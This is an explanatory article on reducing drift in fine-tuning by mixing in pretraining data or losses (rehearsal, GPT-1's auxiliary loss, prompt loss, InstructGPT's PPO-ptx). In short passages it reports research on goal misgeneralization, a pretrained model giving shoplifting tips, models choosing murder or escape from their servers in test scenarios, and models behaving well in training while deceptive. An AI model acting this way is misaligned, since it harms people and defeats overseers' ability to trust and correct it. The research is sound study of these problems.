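# Mixing Pretraining Data and Pretraining Objectives into Fine-Tuning to Limit Drift

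## What fine-tuning changes, and how pretraining can be kept in the mix

Pretraining is the initial training of a neural network on a large, general body of data. Fine-tuning trains the network further, using far less data and computing time. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model to give it a new skill or manner, but this often changes other behavior unintentionally. Drift is any change that fine-tuning causes outside the trained task. One family of remedies continues pretraining while the model learns the new task. Some of these remedies mix pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Others apply the pretraining loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small) to the new data.

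### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, its internal numbers, to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next. The loss is low when the model gave the real text a high probability. This is next-token prediction, the pretraining objective of language models. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model of images and captions, has a different one: a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of matching image-text pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs in the same batch.

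A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, which is not the same as answering people. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reproduces an example from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. Given a question about stealing from a grocery store, the pretrained model GPT-3 continued with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, answered the question by giving tips for stealing.

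Two kinds of fine-tuning turn the first sort of model into the second. In supervised fine-tuning, people (or another model) write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers token by token. For today's language models, the loss therefore has the same form as in pretraining, and only the data differ. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. A network called a reward model learns to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score well. This stage has no target text, and a high score does not depend on predicting ordinary documents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) adds a recent stage, reinforcement learning against rewards that a program can verify.

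### Why training on new data alone damages old performance

Training moves the weights in small steps down the gradient of the loss. If $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient on the new data and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. To first order, the loss on the old data then changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

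Training on the new data lowers the old loss if the two gradients point broadly the same way, and raises it if they point against each other. After long pretraining, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the next term of the expansion dominates. This term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. Near a minimum it is never negative, so almost any sizeable update raises the old loss. Since the update contains no old data, nothing in it counteracts this increase.

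Psychologists observed forgetting in small neural networks long before language models. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) recounts the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) that made the problem famous. They trained a network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 facts involving two. Within one to five passes through the new facts, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes it was 1%, and by 15 passes the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the abrupt loss catastrophic interference, now commonly known as catastrophic forgetting. They and Ratcliff (1990) attributed it to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalize.

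The obvious way to reduce forgetting is rehearsal, which means training on old data, or a stand-in for it, alongside the new. Many recent papers call it replay. Researchers tried it almost at once. French credits several groups with versions from 1989 on, all of which made forgetting less severe. Robins (1995) is often cited as the origin of rehearsal, but his contribution was a way to rehearse when the old data are gone. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs with the new data. They worked less well than the real old data, but well enough to prevent catastrophic loss.

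Pretraining does not keep modern language models from forgetting during fine-tuning, though early results suggested it might. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that interference disappeared in networks first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain, presumably because new items then resembled old ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Plain fine-tuning improved the model's performance on mathematical text but raised its loss on the web text.

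Their experiments also separate two causes of forgetting that the gradient argument combines: the missing signal from old data, which rehearsal supplies, and limited model capacity. A model of 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not hold English and Spanish well at the same time, so every gain in Spanish made its English worse, even with rehearsal. A counterpart trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the number of training steps grew in inverse proportion.

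### Lost ability, narrow learning and changed goals

Forgetting, poor generalization and misalignment need separate measurements, though papers on fine-tuning often treat one measurement as if it covered all three. Forgetting is the loss of something the model could do before. Poor generalization, or out-of-distribution (OOD) loss, is a drop in performance on inputs that differ from the fine-tuning data, compared with the model before fine-tuning or with another way of training it. Misalignment concerns how the model uses its abilities, which can change even if it keeps all of them.

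Robot experiments show the difference between the first two most clearly. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, took a robot-control model pretrained on 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on a new one, such as putting a pot on a stove, using about 45 demonstrations. They then tested it on the new task in familiar scenes, on the new task with moved objects, added clutter and other backgrounds, and on 20 of the old tasks. As fine-tuning went on, performance in familiar scenes rose while performance on the old tasks fell, which is forgetting. At every checkpoint they tested, the model also did much worse in the altered scenes than in the familiar ones. The altered scenes may just be harder, so that gap alone doesn't prove that fine-tuning did harm. Stronger evidence comes from comparing models on the same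 altered scenes, where a model made by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning beat both the pretrained model and the fine-tuned one.

Researchers usually measure forgetting in language models as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, or as the fall in accuracy on benchmarks that the model handled before. Loss registers small changes, but a rise of 0.05 is hard to interpret. Marek and colleagues therefore convert it into an equivalent amount of pretraining. A value of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts the old text as well as if it had pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret but cover only the skills they test. Both measures can also overstate the damage. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed in 1989 that a network that fails on every old item may relearn them very quickly. According to French, later work found forgetting that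 was not so easily reversed.

Ability scores don't measure changes in a model's goals or values. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, after fine-tuning on answers that Claude had written from the standpoint of a philosophy of impermanence, which were meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself. They measured ability with GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the trained behavior by how often the model chose murder or escape from its servers in test scenarios. The fine-tuning made those choices less frequent but also lowered GPQA accuracy. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts from the start recovered most of the accuracy and kept the good behavior. Training on the same kind of answers only afterwards also recovered accuracy, but the good behavior wore away,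 a loss that GPQA scores alone would not have shown.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that the structures behind aligned behavior may break more easily than those behind core abilities when the data shift, though it acknowledges that there is little theory or experimental evidence on this yet. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, a result that *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups with goal misgeneralization.

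### Goal misgeneralization, and the case for keeping pretraining

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but it pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it for agents trained by reward and gives the standard example, an agent in the video game CoinRun that still solves new levels skillfully but no longer goes for the coin. Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system. They say it occurs when the model has the abilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behavior there fits some other goal instead. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

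The main example is an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order, with an expert partner to follow during training. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe each one. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first case is a goal failure. It is also the worse outcome, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, and the agent that competently followed the wrong partner scored far below that.

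The reward was correct throughout, but "follow your partner" earned the same reward in training as "visit the spheres in order". InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting may be another case of this. If nearly all the training questions were innocent, "be informative" fitted them as well as "be informative unless it does harm". Shah and colleagues note that InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness first, so the feedback itself may have favored the harmful answer, in which case the goal did not misgeneralize.

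If the failure comes from data that fit several goals, broader data should help. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Longer training episodes fixed this. The same paper lists pretraining among the ways to get robustness through scale. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) links pretraining to the problem more directly. A classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles cannot tell whether it should sort by color or shape. The paper found that pretraining makes models better at picking out the examples whose labels would settle such a question. The proposal to keep pretraining in the mix extends this reasoning. When narrow fine-tuning data leave the goal unclear, a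 model that retains what it learned from broad data has a better chance of inferring the goal as people would. This extrapolation is sensible, but neither paper tested whether continued pretraining during fine-tuning changes which goal a model ends up with.

There are reasons to doubt that preserving pretraining helps. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better generalization can make matters worse, because an agent that plans with a biased reward model will pursue the wrong goal more competently if it has a more accurate picture of the world. Preserving pretraining also preserves whatever tendencies came with it. Brown and Young trained small maze agents to seek one object and then another, and tested 108 of them on pairs of objects that no agent had faced in training. Their choices were fairly consistent, and the agents were still drawn to features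 of the first goal after the second stage, even where that stage gave no reward for them. These are toy agents with no language and no pretraining in the usual sense, so the result shows little more than that early preferences can persist through later training.

A more speculative dispute concerns deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit later. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that pretraining is unlikely to produce this, since the model would need a goal that extends beyond a very long pretraining run and much of fine-tuning. *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* argues that a model already deceptive in pretraining would probably foresee fine-tuning and remain deceptive through it. Both could be right, because Wheaton's claim is about how likely a model is to become deceptive in pretraining,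 and the other essay's is about what happens if it does.

Other remedies for goal misgeneralization do not involve pretraining. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, trains the agent to minimize its largest shortfall from the best possible result instead of maximizing its average reward.

### One loss, two choices

Most of the methods that keep pretraining in the mix minimize some version of

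$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{pre}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss for the new task, $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining loss and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer picks. When $L_{\text{pre}}$ comes from old data, a step now changes the old loss by about $-\eta\,(g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2)$. The added term always lowers the old loss, and it grows as soon as the model drifts away from the old minimum. Training settles where $g_{\text{task}} = -\lambda\, g_{\text{old}}$, so $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate: at $\lambda = 10$, the value Marek and colleagues used to hold forgetting down, the model stops where a further drop of 0.1 in task loss would cost a rise of 0.01 in pretraining loss.

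Developers often mix pretraining examples into each batch instead of setting an explicit weight $\lambda$ on the pretraining loss. If a share $r$ of the examples comes from pretraining data, the average loss is $(1-r)L_{\text{task}} + rL_{\text{pre}}$, which gives the two losses the same relative weight as $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. A share of 10% corresponds to a weight of about 0.11, and a weight of 10 corresponds to a share of about 91%.

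The formula does not specify which data go into $L_{\text{pre}}$. A developer can apply the pretraining loss to pretraining data or to the new task's data. Training on pretraining data holds the model directly to its earlier predictions. Applying the pretraining loss to new data only keeps the model learning in the same way as before, which does not guarantee that it will keep those predictions.

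| Method | Data for the pretraining term | Loss on those data | Task loss beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Pretraining data or a stand-in | Pretraining loss | Loss for the new task |
| GPT-1's auxiliary loss (2018) | The new task's own text | Next-token prediction | Supervised task loss |
| Contrastive fine-tuning of CLIP | The new task's images, with labels written as captions | Contrastive loss | None |
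| PPO-ptx, in InstructGPT (2022) | Pretraining text | Next-token prediction | Reward from human feedback |

It is also possible to keep the old data and change the loss on them. Marek and colleagues compared next-token prediction with a KL penalty, a cost on how far the model's output probabilities move from those of a reference model, which in their case was a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. If $\pi$ is the frozen copy and the rehearsal text comes from $\pi$ itself, the two have the same target, because

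$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\Vert\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\pi}\left[\log p_\pi(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

and the first term doesn't depend on $\theta$. What remains is the next-token loss, though with noisier gradients in practice.

Next-token prediction and the KL penalty give different results when the rehearsal text does not come from the model's own pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they used another model's data, OLMo 3's, for rehearsal. Measured by average accuracy on three knowledge and science benchmarks, next-token prediction on this text led to more forgetting than no rehearsal, while the KL penalty on the same text removed nearly all the forgetting. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that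 the next-token loss made the model learn a second new body of text, while the penalty only discouraged changes in its predictions.

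## GPT-1: a language-modeling loss added to supervised fine-tuning

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the OpenAI model now known as GPT-1 in the 2018 paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on BooksCorpus, which contains more than 7,000 unpublished books, and then fine-tuned it on one labeled task at a time. In a typical task, the model reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. The answer is a label rather than text, so they added a small output layer that predicts the label from the model's internal state after the last word.

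Such a task no longer requires next-token prediction, but Radford and colleagues kept it as an auxiliary language-modeling loss. Fine-tuning maximized

$$L_3(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{C}} \log P(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

where $x$ is the input text and $y$ its label. With the signs reversed, this is the task loss plus half the next-token loss.

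Both sums run over $\mathcal{C}$, the labeled dataset. The new layer learns to predict the label while the rest of the model keeps predicting each word of the two sentences. This stage doesn't use BooksCorpus, so the method keeps the pretraining objective but not the pretraining data. OpenAI later mixed some pretraining text into InstructGPT's supervised stage.

Radford and colleagues said they added the extra loss because it improved generalization and sped up convergence. They tested the first claim with an ablation, in which they removed the loss and compared the results. They published no learning curves to support the second.

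### The ablation, task by task

| Task | What the model judges | Metric | With extra loss | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation | 45.4 | 47.9 | −2.5 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | Accuracy | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences are paraphrases | F1 | 82.3 | 84.9 | −2.6 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | Pearson correlation | 82.0 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
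| QQP | Whether two Quora questions mean the same | F1 | 70.3 | 69.8 | +0.5 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, mixed sources | Accuracy | 81.8 | 81.1 | +0.7 |
| QNLI | The same, from Wikipedia | Accuracy | 88.1 | 86.9 | +1.2 |
| RTE | The same, from news | Accuracy | 56.0 | 54.4 | +1.6 |
| Average | | | 74.7 | 75.0 | −0.3 |

Adding the language-modeling loss raised scores on four tasks and lowered them on the other four, and the model without it had a slightly higher average. The average is only a rough guide because it mixes four different metrics, but it doesn't support a broad claim that the extra loss improves generalization. Removing pretraining cut the average to 59.9.

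Radford and colleagues concluded that larger datasets benefit from the extra loss and smaller ones do not. But RTE, one of their smallest datasets with 2,490 examples, gained the most, while STS-B, with about 5,700, lost 1.2 points. Task type fits the results at least as well as dataset size, since all three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another gained. Eight tasks are too few to separate the two explanations. The table also gives only one score per task, with no spread across repeated runs, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

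The ablation can't show whether the extra loss reduced forgetting, because Radford and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model only on the task it had just learned. They did not measure its loss on BooksCorpus afterwards, or its performance on anything else it could do before. The ablation also doesn't report out-of-distribution accuracy separately. MNLI has one test set from the same kinds of sources as its training data and another from different kinds, and the full model scored 82.1% on the first and 81.4% on the second. But the ablation gives only one MNLI figure per model, apparently the average of the two, so we can't tell whether the extra loss helped more on the unfamiliar sources.

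### Small datasets and a decaying weight

A year later, Chronopoulou, Baziotis and Potamianos proposed the extra loss explicitly as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Transfer Learning from Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They pretrained a recurrent network, an older design than GPT-1's, on 20 million English tweets and fine-tuned it to classify sentiment, emotion, irony and sarcasm. Their loss has the same form as GPT-1's, but the weight on the language-modeling term decays exponentially from 0.2 to 0.1 during fine-tuning. The new classification layers start with random weights, so their early gradients would add noise to the pretrained layers. The higher initial weight is meant to protect the pretrained layers until the new ones have learned something. A linear decay worked about as well.

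This ablation is more reliable than GPT-1's because it used five runs per task. Adding the extra loss raised the F1 score on all five datasets, by 2.6 to 7.3 points. The largest gain, from 48.5 to 55.8, came on the smallest dataset, 1,995 debate-forum posts labeled for sarcasm. That is the reverse of the pattern Radford and colleagues described. But the second-largest gain, 3.9 points, came on the largest dataset, with 61,854 tweets, so dataset size doesn't explain these results well either. The sarcasm model was also poor before the loss was added. A simple classifier that only counts words scored 60.9 on the same posts, higher than the 56.8 reached by the full method, which adds both the extra loss and staged unfreezing of the pretrained layers.

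Chronopoulou and colleagues took the higher task scores as evidence of less forgetting, but they never measured how well the fine-tuned network still predicted tweets. The extra loss could instead have raised the scores by reducing overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of a small training set.

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) also added a language-modeling loss to counter forgetting, but for tasks with only a few labeled examples. It computes this loss on unlabeled examples of the task, which are usually easier to find. The loss has a weight of only 0.0001 because it is typically much larger than the classification loss. Weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the losses have similar scales.

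### What happens outside the training distribution

In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) ran the out-of-distribution tests missing from the earlier work, fine-tuning RoBERTa on one dataset and testing it on another for the same task. During fine-tuning, they added RoBERTa's pretraining loss, which trains the model to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. One version applied this loss to the task's own text, as GPT-1 did, and another applied it to Wikipedia text from RoBERTa's pretraining data.

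Besides accuracy they measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They sorted predictions into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin. Lower is better. The results on the unfamiliar datasets, averaged over five runs and given in percent, were:

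| Trained on, then tested on | Measure | Plain fine-tuning | Extra loss on task text | Extra loss on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | Accuracy | 79.87 | 79.85 | 79.36 |
| | ECE | 4.06 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| QQP, TwitterPPDB | Accuracy | 86.15 | 86.67 | 86.50 |
| | ECE | 10.09 | 6.49 | 1.27 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | Accuracy | 42.99 | 43.75 | 44.78 |
| | ECE | 8.80 | 7.64 | 5.23 |

The extra loss barely changed out-of-distribution accuracy. It made the models much less overconfident, and on two of the three pairs the pretraining text helped far more than the task text. The gap between the two versions does not isolate the effect of the data, because the version with pretraining text also used a different loss. It trained the model to match the frozen original's probabilities for each hidden word, while the other version trained the model to predict the word itself. The researchers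 also tuned a penalty on the size of the model's internal representations, which may account for part of the improvement.

In another test, which shows more directly what the model forgot, He and colleagues gave Wikipedia passages, which contain no question pairs, to a model fine-tuned to compare questions. A classifier should have low confidence on such input. After three passes through the training data, the model fine-tuned without the extra loss had an average confidence close to 100%. The extra loss on task text reduced this overconfidence slightly, and the version with pretraining text reduced it a great deal.

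### The present form: loss on the prompt

Today's assistants write their answers as text, so they need no separate layer for labels. A training example is a prompt with tokens $P_1,\dots,P_m$ followed by a response with tokens $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and a single next-token loss can cover both:

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(R_j \mid P, R_{<j}) \;-\; \lambda_p\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(P_i \mid P_{<i}).$$

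The second term is GPT-1's auxiliary loss in a new setting, since it trains the model to predict the task's own input. Most developers set $\lambda_p = 0$, which they call masking the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this, arguing that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorize prompts. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on an 11-billion-parameter language model, describes the same practice.

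Masking leaves few tokens to learn from when answers are short. In the classification experiments of *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), it leaves about two per example, the label and an end-of-text marker. Training on every token also makes the fine-tuned classifier a language model of its training text, which some researchers want for its own sake. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) compares this approach with masked training.

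In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested $\lambda_p = 1$, excluding from the loss only the fixed template tokens that mark whose turn it is. They fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama-2-7B on each of seven instruction datasets and scored it on 18 standard tasks. To measure forgetting, we can compare these scores with the original model's average of 49.32, which they also reported. Ordinary masked tuning lowered the average on every dataset, by 0.5 to 4.0 points. Training on the prompts as well recovered some of the drop each time, and on one dataset it raised the average above the original model's.

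The recovery was uneven across skills. On 9,229 examples from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions, masked tuning cut the combined math and coding score from 13.32 to 7.96, and adding loss on the prompts brought it back to 12.50. Commonsense reasoning recovered almost as fully. The multilingual score, which masked tuning had cut from 61.99 to 56.62, fell further to 55.32 with prompt loss, and prompt loss lowered it on six of the seven datasets. This is what one would expect if prompt loss mostly refreshes abilities that the prompts exercise. Rehearsing web text does not have this limit, as long as the text is broad enough. With prompt loss, safety and helpfulness scores rose on four datasets and fell on three.

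Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, a set of 1,030 curated examples, the model with prompt loss predicted the training answers slightly worse than the masked model (a loss of 1.45 against 1.37) but predicted answers from another dataset better (1.17 against 1.32). A KL penalty also preserved the standard scores, but largely by preventing the model from gaining the new ability. On the Dolly set, it restored the average to 49.31, while the model's win rate against GPT-4 in open-ended answers dropped from 2.28% to 0.04%, close to that of the untuned model.

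### When it helps

The evidence for loss on the prompt is strongest when answers are short. Shi and colleagues found that this loss improved open-ended answers more on datasets with long prompts and brief responses, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of length more directly. They reversed the long-answer examples in Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, so that the model reads an answer and predicts the question. In the resulting dataset, prompts averaged about 179 tokens and responses about 15. They trained two Llama models on this dataset and two ordinary versions of Alpaca, using ten values of $\lambda_p$ from 0 to 1.

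Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect of $\lambda_p$ on the two long-answer datasets. On the short-answer one, performance rose and then fell as $\lambda_p$ increased, with a predicted best value of 0.24. The best value also depended on the test. Weights from 0.01 to 0.1 worked best on four benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and short answers, with gains under two percentage points. Weights near 1 worked best on tests of long answers, with gains of about 20 points. The larger figure probably overstates the benefit for ordinary short-answer data, because the prompts in the reversed examples contain Alpaca's original long answers, and loss on those prompts trains the model to write long answers. They also used a single random seed.

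They also found that small nonzero weights on prompt tokens kept the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values than masking did, while weights near 1 moved them further away. At full weight, prompts make up about 92% of the tokens in the short-answer loss, so the model mostly learns to write prompts.

Prompt loss also helps more when training data is scarce. Its advantage grew as Shi and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller samples of one large dataset. But they kept prompts about ten times as long as responses, so the experiment doesn't show that scarcity alone is enough. On LIMA, the smallest of their seven datasets, prompt loss raised the standard scores by 0.81 points and barely changed the win rate in open-ended answers.

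The largest test gives less support for using a single setting. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, weighting the loss on prompt and response tokens separately. Masking the prompt and giving the response full weight never produced the best average score across five benchmarks. Full weight on both was best in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat ordinary masking by 6.55% on average, but some of that gain is luck, because they were picked from many settings using the same benchmark scores. Nine of the 15 gains were below 5%. Some gains also had nothing to do with prompts. For Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best setting gave the prompt no weight and only scaled down the loss on responses.

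Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the best prompt weight was higher where responses were long relative to prompts, which contradicts the advice about short answers. This correlation comes from only three datasets, which differ in much besides length, so it is weak evidence against Huerta-Enochian and Ko's experiment, which changed the length ratio while keeping most of the text the same. Neither study gives developers much reason to expect a gain from full loss on the prompt when answers are long and data is plentiful.

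## InstructGPT: the pretraining loss added to reinforcement learning

GPT-1's extra loss used only the text of the new task. Four years later, InstructGPT brought back the pretraining data during reinforcement learning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three stages. The first stage was supervised training on answers that about 40 contractors wrote to some 13,000 prompts. The second stage trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. It used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model.

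The first reinforcement learning runs lowered scores on public benchmarks, including two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning ability lost as a side effect of training a model to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds the pretraining loss to the reinforcement learning objective.

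### The objective

PPO-ptx adjusts the weights $\phi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi}}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log\pi_\phi(x)\bigr].$$

In the first expectation, $x$ is a customer's prompt and $y$ is the response that the model being trained, $\pi_\phi$, generates. In the second, $x$ is a piece of pretraining text.

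The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the whole response. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the reward model was trained to make the difference between two responses' scores equal the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A one-point difference corresponds to a probability of about 73% that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response.

The KL penalty compares the model with $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log ratio of their probabilities is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi\Vert\pi^{\text{SFT}})$. The penalty is mainly meant to keep the model from getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. At the paper's value of $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is weak. If the model becomes 1,000 times as likely as the frozen copy to give a certain response,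 the penalty for that response is $0.02 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.14$ points of reward.

The pretraining term is the ordinary next-token objective on the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on. Its weight $\gamma$ is 27.8, and setting it to zero gives plain PPO. This weight isn't comparable with GPT-1's 0.5 because the term is traded off against reward.

### A training step

An episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. In each iteration, the model responds to 512 prompts, and the training program randomly divides these episodes into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and then the gradient on pretraining text, multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8, and adds the two before updating the weights.

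Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or 512 per minibatch and 4,096 per iteration. A full run of 256,000 episodes has 500 iterations, 4,000 minibatch updates and about 2 million pretraining examples. Each customer prompt appears roughly eight times. The rehearsal fraction, counted in examples, is 8/9, or 89%.

The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pretraining term, while the number of pretraining examples per episode affects how noisy its gradient is. Using more examples reduces the noise, which matters because $\gamma$, set to 27.8, multiplies the noise along with the gradient. With four examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, preliminary runs earned better ratings from people but took several times as long. OpenAI settled on eight as a compromise, which still doubled the training time compared with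 plain PPO. The extra time was acceptable because the whole stage needed relatively little compute. Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

Both PPO and PPO-ptx started from a supervised model whose training already included some rehearsal. It trained for two passes on the contractors' answers, with 10% pretraining data mixed in (the paper doesn't say whether that means tokens or examples). The researchers also tried 0% and 50%, and the 10% mix led to the best human ratings after reinforcement learning, though they judged the final result not very sensitive to this choice. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx therefore measures the effect of further rehearsal during reinforcement learning.

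### How much ability came back

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models both with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with several (few-shot). HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable, and DROP asks questions that need counting or arithmetic. F1 measures the overlap of words between an answer and the reference answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations. The scores for the largest models were:

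| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, accuracy | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | All |
| | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | All |
| SQuADv2, F1 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| DROP, F1 | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| French to English, BLEU | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
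| | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |

The paper reports that the pretraining term reduced the regressions on all of these datasets and raised HellaSwag performance above GPT-3's, while performance on the other three still lagged. The scores mostly support this summary, though some are better than it suggests and others are worse. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, and the 6-billion-parameter one beat its GPT-3 counterpart, 63.8 to 62.3. Without worked examples, the two smaller models gained almost nothing on SQuADv2 from the pretraining term, and the 6-billion-parameter model scored lower on DROP with the term (10.6) than without it (12.3).

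The zero-shot scores on DROP probably overstate the forgetting. A separate 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples, far below GPT-3, but 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to a question without examples, which is drift, but the model could evidently still do the task when the prompt showed what an answer should look like. For example, a model would lose F1 points if it answered in a full sentence where the test expects a number. The few-shot scores measure forgetting better, and on those plain PPO still lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation.

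Scores fell on some benchmarks but rose on RTE, also one of GPT-1's tasks. The largest model's few-shot accuracy there was 61.4% for GPT-3, 71.1% with PPO, and 76.5% with PPO-ptx.

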